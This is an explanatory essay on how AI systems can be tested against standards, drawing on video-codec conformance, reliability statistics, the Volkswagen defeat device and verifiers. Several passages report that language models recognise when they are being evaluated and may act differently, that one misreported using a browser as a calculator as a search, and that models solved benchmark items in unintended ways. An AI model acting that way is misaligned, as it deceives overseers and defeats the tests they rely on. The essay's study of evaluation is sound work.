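Unlike AILuminate, the Chinese procedure also tests for excessive refusal. It uses a second bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and a third of at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank includes questions about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and about gender, age and health. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything or answering everything.

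The 90 percent limit is in the main text of the standard. The two refusal limits appear only in an appendix of reference methods, while the main text requires the model to refuse obviously extreme or leading questions and answer all others. The assessment in the appendix has only two possible results, compliant or non-compliant.

So far this is a rather loose performance standard, but it also regulates training. Before collecting data from a website or another source, the company has to check a sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. If the source passes, the company has to check the data again after collecting it. Under the appendix, people have to check at least 4,000 items of each kind of filtered training data, such as text or images, and find at least 96 percent acceptable. Software has to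 check at least a tenth of the data and find at least 98 percent acceptable.

Other rules cover copyright, consent to use personal information, and the people who label training examples. The person who labels an item may not also review it. Companies must use several sources of data for each language, check the model for backdoors, and treat the safety of its output as a main measure of quality during training.

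Some of these rules have aims that testing outputs couldn't achieve. Consent concerns how a company obtained a person's data, and a model's outputs might never show that it was trained on that data. Other rules, such as the 5 percent limit for sources, seem to be a second safeguard in case the tests miss something. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

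### Company documents on how a model should behave

The Chinese standard and AILuminate mostly describe what a model should avoid. AI companies have published longer documents that also describe what it should do. The best known, OpenAI's Model Spec, first appeared in 2024 and ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of a business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. The document also gives sample requests with better and worse responses. In H.264's terms, it is an attempt to write down *A*(*x*) for every possible conversation.

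In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested how well 16 models from six developers follow such documents. They broke the documents into more than 100 separate statements, generated prompts aimed at each one, and had language models judge the responses. At a minimum, they expected a company's model to satisfy the company's own document when the company's own model was the judge. This requirement is modest, because a model and a judge from the same company may well misread a rule in the same way, yet compliance gaps still reached 20 percent.

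Sometimes the problem is in the document that specifies a model's behavior. A rule to assume good intentions and a rule against helping with crime are both reasonable, but they conflict when a stranger asks how to open a locked car. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such conflicts by generating scenarios in which a model has to sacrifice one legitimate principle for another. They tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Strong disagreement was a good sign of a problem in the documents, such as contradictory principles or ambiguous wording.

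Zhang and colleagues also had three language models judge responses against OpenAI's document, and the judges agreed only moderately. The text of H.264 settles any disagreement between two decoders, but two judges who disagree about whether a response was "helpful" or "respectful" may both have a defensible reading of OpenAI's document. More examples and clearer priorities would settle some of these disputes, and companies do revise their documents. But to remove every ambiguity, a company would have to decide in advance how the model should handle situations nobody has thought of.

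A standard can use a behaviour document as a public statement of what a company intends, and a large gap between the document and the model's behaviour is worth reporting. But such documents aren't yet precise enough for all competent testers to agree on whether a model passes or fails.

### Metrics, thresholds and values

Even when every input has a known answer, somebody has to decide how to turn thousands of right and wrong answers into a pass or fail. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) call these decisions "techno-normative choices", because they look technical but also settle which errors and risks people should accept. They examine four such choices: which metrics to use, how to weigh them against each other, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold for acceptance. Their case study is the EU's AI Act, which requires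 an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photos of moles.

Which program looks best depends on the metric. Suppose 10,000 people each submit a photo, and 20 of them have melanoma. One program always answers "benign". Program A finds 12 of the melanomas and wrongly refers 50 healthy people to a dermatologist. Program B finds 19 and wrongly refers 500. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, recall is the share of melanomas the program finds, and precision is the share of referred people who have melanoma.

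| Program | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 99.8% | 0% | Undefined |
| A | 99.4% | 60% | 19.4% |
| B | 95.0% | 95% | 3.7% |

The program that never reports a melanoma has the highest accuracy, because melanoma is so rare in this group that missing every case barely lowers the score. Program B clearly has the highest recall, and program A has the highest precision.

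Combining the metrics doesn't avoid the choice. F1, which Moonshot used for tool calls, combines precision and recall and gives A 29 percent and B 7 percent. Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas found and the share of healthy people correctly cleared. It gives A 80 percent and B 95 percent. Researchers use both metrics for this kind of problem. A committee that wrote either one into a standard would in effect be choosing between the two programs, perhaps without realising it.

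The value judgement becomes clearer with an explicit weight. Let *U* be the number of needless referrals that would be as bad as one missed melanoma. The total harm is then

harm = *U* × missed melanomas + needless referrals

For the program that always answers "benign", this is 20*U*. For A it is 8*U* + 50, and for B it is *U* + 500. The first program is best if *U* is below about 4, A is best between 4 and 64, and B is best above 64. Statistics can't determine the right value of *U*, which depends on how many of the missed patients would die, how long the queue for a dermatologist is, and how much anxiety a false alarm causes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people reject weighing a death against the efficiency of a health service, in which case no value of *U* is right.

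The score also depends on which patients are in the test set. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 of the 20 melanomas are on dark skin, and A finds only one of those but 11 of the 15 on lighter skin. Its recall is 60 percent overall, 73 percent for lighter skin and 20 percent for dark skin. A test set with no dark-skinned patients would give 73 percent and hide the problem. Developers can balance a test set by skin tone, sex and age, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each combination, so eventually they have to decide which groups matter most. They also have to decide how to divide the photos between training and testing, because if different photos of the same patient end up in both, the score may be a poor guide to how the program will do with new patients.

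The standard could fix the measurements and leave the pass mark to the buyer, as NIST does with face recognition. Separate figures for misses and false alarms let a hospital apply its own value of *U*, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that separate metrics also make the choices easier to see than a single combined score. But the buyer often doesn't bear the consequences of an error. A clinic that pays for every referral may prefer A, while its patients would probably prefer B. A standard meant to protect patients can't leave the pass mark entirely to the clinic.

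Setting a common threshold is also hard because the level required can depend on how people use the program. A program that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should arguably do at least as well as the dermatologist, and somebody has to decide whether that means an average dermatologist or an excellent one. A lower level may be enough if people use the same program only in addition to their usual visits to a general practitioner. A pass mark for melanoma software would therefore have to specify how a clinic uses the program as well as how many melanomas it must find.

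## What passing a set of tests proves

Once a committee has agreed on a pass mark for melanoma software, a tester can apply it only to the photos in the test set, but the clinic wants to know how the software will do on future patients. Every test raises the question of whether its results will hold for untested cases. There are good reasons to expect that they will for a video decoder, but the reasons are weaker for a trained network and depend heavily on where the tests came from.

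### Features that engineers can list

H.264's tests don't cover every case, but an engineer can reasonably trust most decoders that pass them. A decoder follows written rules, and the test suite checks those rules feature by feature. The edge-smoothing filter, for instance, is a short procedure that works the same way on a cartoon and a football match. A test bitstream of 100 small pictures, each with 396 blocks, tests the filter on 39,600 blocks. If every sample comes out right, an unusual combination of numbers could still expose a fault, but a change of subject alone would not.

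Combinations of features are harder to cover. A format with 30 optional features has 435 pairs of them and more than a billion combinations in all. One bitstream can contain many pairs, so engineers can cover the pairs with a modest suite. For larger combinations, they can use the design to work out which features share data and concentrate on those. They can also record which lines of code the tests have run and write new tests for the rest.

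A trained network has no such list of features. The code that runs it is short and repetitive, and a single question to a chatbot may run nearly all of it. The behaviour comes from the weights, and nobody can pick out the weights that handle drug doses and test them one case at a time. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that testing methods borrowed from software verification can give guarantees, but only with a deep understanding of the system, which is often lacking for general-purpose AI.

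Success on one question is some evidence about similar questions, but it is hard to know which questions are similar for the network. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes measuring a "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the horizon was 20 with one wording of the problem and 10 with another. A random sample of problems can easily miss gaps like these and still produce a high average score.

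A decoder needs only one run per bitstream because a second would produce identical output, but a single answer from a language model doesn't establish how it usually responds, even to the prompt tested. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using different random seeds and amounts of randomness. For about 7.5 percent of the prompts, a single answer misrepresented the model's usual response.

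### What a clean sheet is worth

Without a list of features, the tester has to rely on statistics. Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of all cases, and the tester draws *n* cases at random and independently. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

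The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, at least 95 percent of such test runs would have included a failure.

| Clean tests | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be zero. But for a service used 1.2 billion times a week, a rate of one in a million means 1,200 failures a week, and a rate of 0.3 percent means 3.6 million. One failure in 1,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.47 percent, and the tester would have to reach about 1,600 tests without a second failure to bring it back to 0.3 percent.

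*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to eight published sets of AI safety tests and defends their use for detecting common failures. If a model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time, 299 prompts are enough to see at least one with 95 percent probability, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. A rate of 0.1 percent requires almost 3,000 prompts, more than any of the sets contains. Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding one model's harm rate. To show reliably that a new version has halved a harm rate of 1 percent, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each version.

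Those figures assume independent tests, and test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one request for a fake passport, it will probably refuse the next nine as well. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

effective number of tests = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 to 1. With ten prompts per template and *ρ* = 0.1, a thousand prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones. With 25 per template, that number falls to about 294, and the upper bound is roughly 1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for a thousand independent prompts.

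Accuracy scores raise a similar question. NIST's report AI 800-3 proposes statistical models for the uncertainty in these scores and applies them to results from 22 language models. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. A system that gets 180 of 200 questions right has scored 90 percent on those 200. As an estimate of its accuracy on all questions of that kind, 90 percent has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and asking the same 200 questions again doesn't remove it.

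A data centre can run three million chatbot tests because it can run many at once, but judging the answers is harder. One person spending a minute on each would need about 28 working years. Grading software is faster, but if it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, people still have to read 3,000 false alarms, and any harmful answers it misses won't be counted.

### Tests that don't resemble use

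The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use. Suppose a chatbot never fails in English but gives a harmful answer to 20 percent of questions in Portuguese, which make up 5 percent of its traffic. Its true failure rate is 1 percent. If the tester runs a thousand tests in English, the chatbot will pass them all and the tester will report an upper bound of 0.3 percent, and more tests in English would push that bound further below the true rate.

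Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety suites with 9,089 real questions to chatbots to measure how far the suites are from ordinary use. The suites' prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real questions. The difference is partly intended, because the suites imitate people who want to misuse the model. Kaur could find no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with, so it is unknown whether they imitate such people well.

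Random testing can't predict how often a model will fail with hostile users, because they search for inputs that make it fail. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will probably miss it, but the first person to find it can post it online. The failure rate for anyone who copies the prompt may then be close to 100 percent. By contrast, the H.264 decoder claim covers valid bitstreams from attackers too, because the correct output doesn't depend on who wrote the bitstream.

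Skilled attackers working for the tester can make a pass more informative. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert team breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If a model was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before the test and the team fails to break it, the odds that it is unsafe fall from 1:1 to 1:9. A fixed list of prompts might need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But someone has to measure the team's two success rates on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and developers seldom report such measurements. A hundred attempts by one expert who learns from each answer also count as a single trial.

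Updates are the other problem, because a passing result applies to one version of the weights, instructions and filters, and companies change all of these. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The typical variation during one model's time in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the standing instructions in between. A tester who certifies the launch version may know little about the system customers are using two months later.

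### Butler and Finelli on software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers had this problem long before language models. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined systems such as flight controls, where a failure can kill people. The usual requirement was a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. At one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is

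10 hours / 10^−9 = 10^10 hours

or about 1.14 million years. Running ten copies of the system at once shortens the expected wait for a single failure to about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then looked at two ways around this. One is to plot how the failure rate falls with each bug repaired, then extend the line to predict later rates. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

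The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers would again need an impractical amount of testing to prove that two versions almost never fail together. The same objection applies to taking the majority answer from several language models, since models trained on much the same text probably share many errors.

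Butler and Finelli point out one exception to this argument. If a system receives an input only once a month, and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Chatbots come fairly close to this exception, because a company can test as many questions in a day as one user would ask in a lifetime. AI agents that work on a task for hours are much more like aircraft. Three million tests of an eight-hour task would take 24 million hours, and each test would need realistic files, websites and people for the agent to deal with.

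### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers have recently found ways to learn more from a small test. A single answer is either harmful or not, but prompts vary in how likely they are to produce a harmful answer. A prompt that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average would almost always look safe in a normal test, yet it is much more worrying than one that does so once in a billion.

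Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. They found that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink towards zero by a constant factor. In the invented example below, the exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the forecast multiplies it by two thirds again at each further step.

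| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The method used by Jones and colleagues fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risks among 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. These forecasts are coarse, but simply counting harmful answers would often have given zero. The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so they don't cover attackers who adapt or new kinds of use.

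*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. The copy produces harmful answers often, and the tester corrects for this by giving each one a weight:

weight = probability of the answer in the original / its probability in the unsafe copy

Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer 20 percent of the time, and each such answer is 2,000 times as likely in the copy as in the original. The original's rate is then 0.20/2,000, or one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the copy would contain about 100 harmful answers, while 500 from the original would most likely contain none. The paper reports estimating probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not use an unsafe copy. Its method interrupts the original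 model as it writes and devotes more of the testing budget to the beginnings that seem most likely to end in the rare failure.

These methods make one-in-a-million failures much easier to study than Butler and Finelli's argument might suggest. But someone still has to choose in advance which failure to look for, and the methods assume that a system behaves the same way in the laboratory as it would anywhere else.

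### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen began selling a new generation of diesel cars in the United States for the 2009 model year. They passed the official emissions test, in which a car runs through a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers in a laboratory while instruments analyse the exhaust. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile. Manufacturers could choose how to meet this performance standard, but the test procedure was exact.

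The software in the engine computer detected the test from signals such as the car's speed, engine running time, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the emission controls fully when the signals matched the test and cut them back on the road. US law already banned such "defeat devices", but the standard test could not detect this one.

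In 2013 a team at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work partly because it expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had met the standard when tested on rollers in a laboratory. On the road, the team reported in May 2014, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly at or below the limit.

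Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars in 2015 and found that emissions on the road were still too high. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted what the software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

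A thousand more runs on the rollers would have produced a thousand more passes, and the 3/*n* rule would have put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3%. Testing three cars on real roads was more informative because the conditions matched normal driving.

The European Union was already preparing an on-road test, and the scandal made the work much more urgent. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test as well as one in the laboratory. A car carrying portable instruments drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on a motorway. Traffic, weather and hills differ each time, so there is no fixed schedule for software to recognise. This variation also makes the results less precise. At first the on-road limit for nitrogen oxides was 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car instead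 of 80, and the EU later tightened it. Manufacturers can still choose how to build the engine.

### Training towards the benchmark

Developers can fit an AI system to a test without intending to cheat. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model, each of which would get 80 percent of all possible questions right. On a test with 500 questions, their scores will vary by luck alone, and the best of the 100 will get about 84.5 percent. If the company releases that version and advertises its score, it will overstate the model's accuracy by about 4.5 points, and the model would get only about 80 percent on a fresh set of questions.

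Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This does little harm in H.264 testing, because an engineer who repairs a decoder until it passes every test bitstream has usually built a correct decoder. Each repair fixes how the decoder follows a rule that applies to all other bitstreams too. A developer who trains a model on test questions may improve the underlying skill, or may only improve the answers to those questions. Scoring the model on questions kept out of its training stops it from memorising the answers, but practice on the same type of question can still raise the score.

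In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it came second. The version Meta released for download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

In a less dramatic case, Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 83.97 to 83.73 percent after better checks found three more problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. The correction is too small to affect anyone's choice of model, but it suggests that careful developers can find and report such effects.

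NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft numbered AI 200-2 and open for comment from August to October, describes a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own aims. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, reports that the draft cites Goodhart's law and warns that a system optimised for a benchmark may not do as well in the real world. The draft recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions, and sets no standard list of tests that every system must pass. This flexibility makes it harder to optimise a system for a single test, but it also gives up the common set of tests that H.264 has. If each organisation builds its own test, passing one is little evidence that a system would pass another.

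### How often models recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect when a car was being tested on rollers, but language models can often distinguish a test from real use without anyone programming them to.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from a real user. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the sessions from each type of traditional test as tests, and mislabelled 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the mislabelled conversations came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

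That experiment measures what the model can recognise when asked. The subject comes up less in ordinary sessions. The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of sessions in two groups of tests for undesirable behaviour, and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. But written reasoning can leave things out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that the internal values in each differed between test prompts and real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple statistical detector could pick out the test more than 70 percent of the time. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 29 percent of sessions in the main behaviour tests showed internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test.

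A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but there is some evidence that recognition has an effect. Williams and colleagues found that reasoning about the evaluation seemed to influence the model's decisions more often in tests for undesirable behaviour than in simulated real use. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios. The model had remarked so often that it was being tested that the company did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

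This uncertainty damages a standard even if most models behave the same whether or not they recognise a test. The tester has to show that recognition made no difference, and can't do so by adding more recognisable tests.

### Hidden tests, real use and a look inside

The simplest remedy is to keep the questions secret, as AILuminate does, or to refresh them often, as China's GB/T 45654-2025 requires. Either makes it easier to expose versions that passed by luck, but neither stops a system from recognising that it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars would have passed a secret speed schedule too, as long as the test was run on rollers as usual, and Williams and colleagues found private tests as easy to recognise as public ones. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions or the verdicts on the answers, whereas anyone can rerun a published H.264 test bitstream and dispute the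 result.

The closest equivalent of the on-road test uses real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an older model, cut them off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures, the new model showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. Before the release of GPT-5.4, they forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways, though they changed part of the method after the release but before looking at the results. Over several releases, when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time.

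Some forecasts were poor. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, they did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce. Very rare failures are a more lasting limit. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10 percent chance of containing it.

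Only the developer has recent conversations on this scale. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. An independent tester could accept that error for common failures. A standard could also require developers to let an accredited laboratory run the test on private data, with suitable protection for users.

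Once a system is in service, its users try far more cases than any laboratory. A thousand tests have about one chance in a thousand of finding a one-in-a-million fault. With 1.2 billion uses a week, the fault will occur about 1,200 times, and if users report one case in a hundred, the developer will get about a dozen reports in the first week. Incident reports can therefore reveal faults that testing would almost certainly miss. But they arrive after the harm, and they often miss mistakes that users don't notice, such as a plausible but wrong dose. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without also knowing the number of uses and the share of failures that people report. Incidents can still change an overall judgement of risk. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty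 after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

All of these remedies leave the method open. A developer can train a model in any way and still submit it for testing on secret questions, replay old conversations through it and report incidents.

Looking inside the model restricts developers somewhat more. With access to the weights, a tester can make the unsafe copy needed to estimate rare failures, or look for internal signs that the model has recognised a test. Anthropic also suppressed those signs while testing Claude Mythos Preview. If a model behaves worse when the signs are suppressed, its original score was partly due to recognising the test. Such an inspection doesn't dictate how to train a model, and a developer could keep the weights secret from everyone except the inspector. But the tools depend on a particular kind of network, and a new design might work better and be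 harder to inspect. A standard that required a successful inspection to pass would rule out that design, however good its answers were.

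## Checking each output instead of the system

Testers don't have to predict how a system will behave on untested cases if they can check every output before anyone uses it. In the third comparison, the AI system takes the place of the encoder, and a verifier accepts or rejects each output. If the verifier catches every failure, a system that fails nine times in ten is as safe to use as one that fails once in a million, though it wastes far more computing time.

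### Why checking can be easier than finding

The number 8051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. One person looking for them might divide 8051 by each prime number in turn, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83. Another might notice that 8051 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Both get 83 × 97, and anyone can check the answer with one multiplication, without knowing which method produced it.

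The gap between finding and checking can be much wider. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of an employee at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed list by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

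A fast method may exist that nobody has discovered. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the chance that it can't at 96 percent. Standards bodies don't have to wait for a proof, since a verifier is useful wherever checking is easier than solving with the methods people have now.

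### Soundness and completeness

Let *A*(*x*) again be the set of acceptable outputs for an input *x*. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong output:

if the verifier accepts *y* for input *x*, then *y* ∈ *A*(*x*)

It is *complete* if it never rejects a right one:

if *y* ∈ *A*(*x*), then the verifier accepts *y* for input *x*

Multiplying 83 by 97 is both a sound and a complete check. A verifier could be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but it would be useless either way. An unsound verifier accepts some wrong outputs, and an incomplete one rejects some correct outputs, which wastes good work. If it rejects them because their form is unfamiliar, it can also take away the developer's freedom to choose a method.

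H.264 conformance testing checks a bitstream by running it through the reference decoder. This tests only the format, not the quality, and the tester doesn't supply the original film. A verifier that checked only the output would be of little use for most AI products, because buyers need to know whether the output is a good response to what they asked.

### Answers that come with evidence

Some answers are hard to check on their own. Suppose a host asks a program whether 200 guests can sit at two tables so that nobody is seated with someone they have quarrelled with. If the program answers "no", the host cannot easily tell whether it is right.

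In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) recommend that programs supply evidence with each answer. A certifying algorithm takes an input *x* and produces an output *y* and a witness *w*, the evidence that *y* is correct. A separate checker reads all three and accepts or rejects *y*.

If the guests can be seated, the witness is a seating plan, and the checker goes through the list of quarrels to confirm that each pair sits at different tables. If they can't, the witness is a ring containing an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. In a ring of five, if the first guest sits at table one, the second must sit at table two, the third at table one, the fourth at table two and the fifth at table one. But the fifth has quarrelled with the first, so no arrangement works. The checker only has to count the guests in the ring and look up their quarrels.

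The host needs a correct checker and has to understand why an odd ring rules out a seating plan, but doesn't need to trust the program or its author, or know how the program found the ring. McConnell and colleagues stress the need for understanding, because even a simple check won't convince a user who can't see what it proves. Checkers are often short enough for engineers to prove them correct, and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) sets out a method for doing so.

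The checker may reject an output because the answer is wrong or because the witness is bad. A program that gives the right answer with a bad witness fails, so the producer has to do the extra work of finding a good one.

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but many problems have no known witness that is easy to check. A finished school timetable is its own witness, so the school can always check it. But if the software reports that no valid timetable exists, the school may have to trust that report, because no known kind of short witness works for every school.

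### Programs that carry proofs

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to software from untrusted sources. In their paper *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, the kernel, which is the core of an operating system, publishes a safety policy. The policy might, for example, allow a program to read only memory cells 0 to 63. The program's producer attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is valid, runs the program without monitoring it.

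If the program reads cell number *i*, the proof must show that 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 63 whenever the program reaches that instruction. For example, an earlier line might stop the program if *i* is out of range, and the proof can then refer to that line. The producer has to find the proof, which is hard, and the kernel only has to check it.

The kernel doesn't need to know who the producer is. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* points out that the check requires no cryptography or outside authority. If somebody alters the program on its way to the kernel, the proof will usually no longer match the code, and the kernel will reject it. If the proof still matches, the altered program also obeys the policy.

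Producers can write the program in any way they can prove safe, but the guarantee covers only the policy. A program that reads permitted cells and then computes the wrong result from them will pass.

### AI-written mathematics in Lean

One impressive use of verifiers with AI is in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks every step. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component that users must trust. They class everything else, including code from language models, as "untrusted search".

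On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof, found and written by its Claude model, of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released another AI-written proof later the same day. Both came with Lean versions, and the conjecture is now a theorem.

The theorem concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

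determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a larger table, both calculations take every way of choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply the chosen entries together. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) works out both for a 3×3 table of the digits 1 to 9 in order and gets a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

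A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand multiplications. The new theorem establishes that the permanent has no comparable shortcut for large tables if the only operations allowed are addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations for a table with *n* rows, which has the form

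2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c*. A comparable shortcut would need at most about *n*^*k* operations for some fixed power *k*, which is the same as 2^(*k* log *n*). Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*, no such *k* is large enough. (The theorem doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply.)

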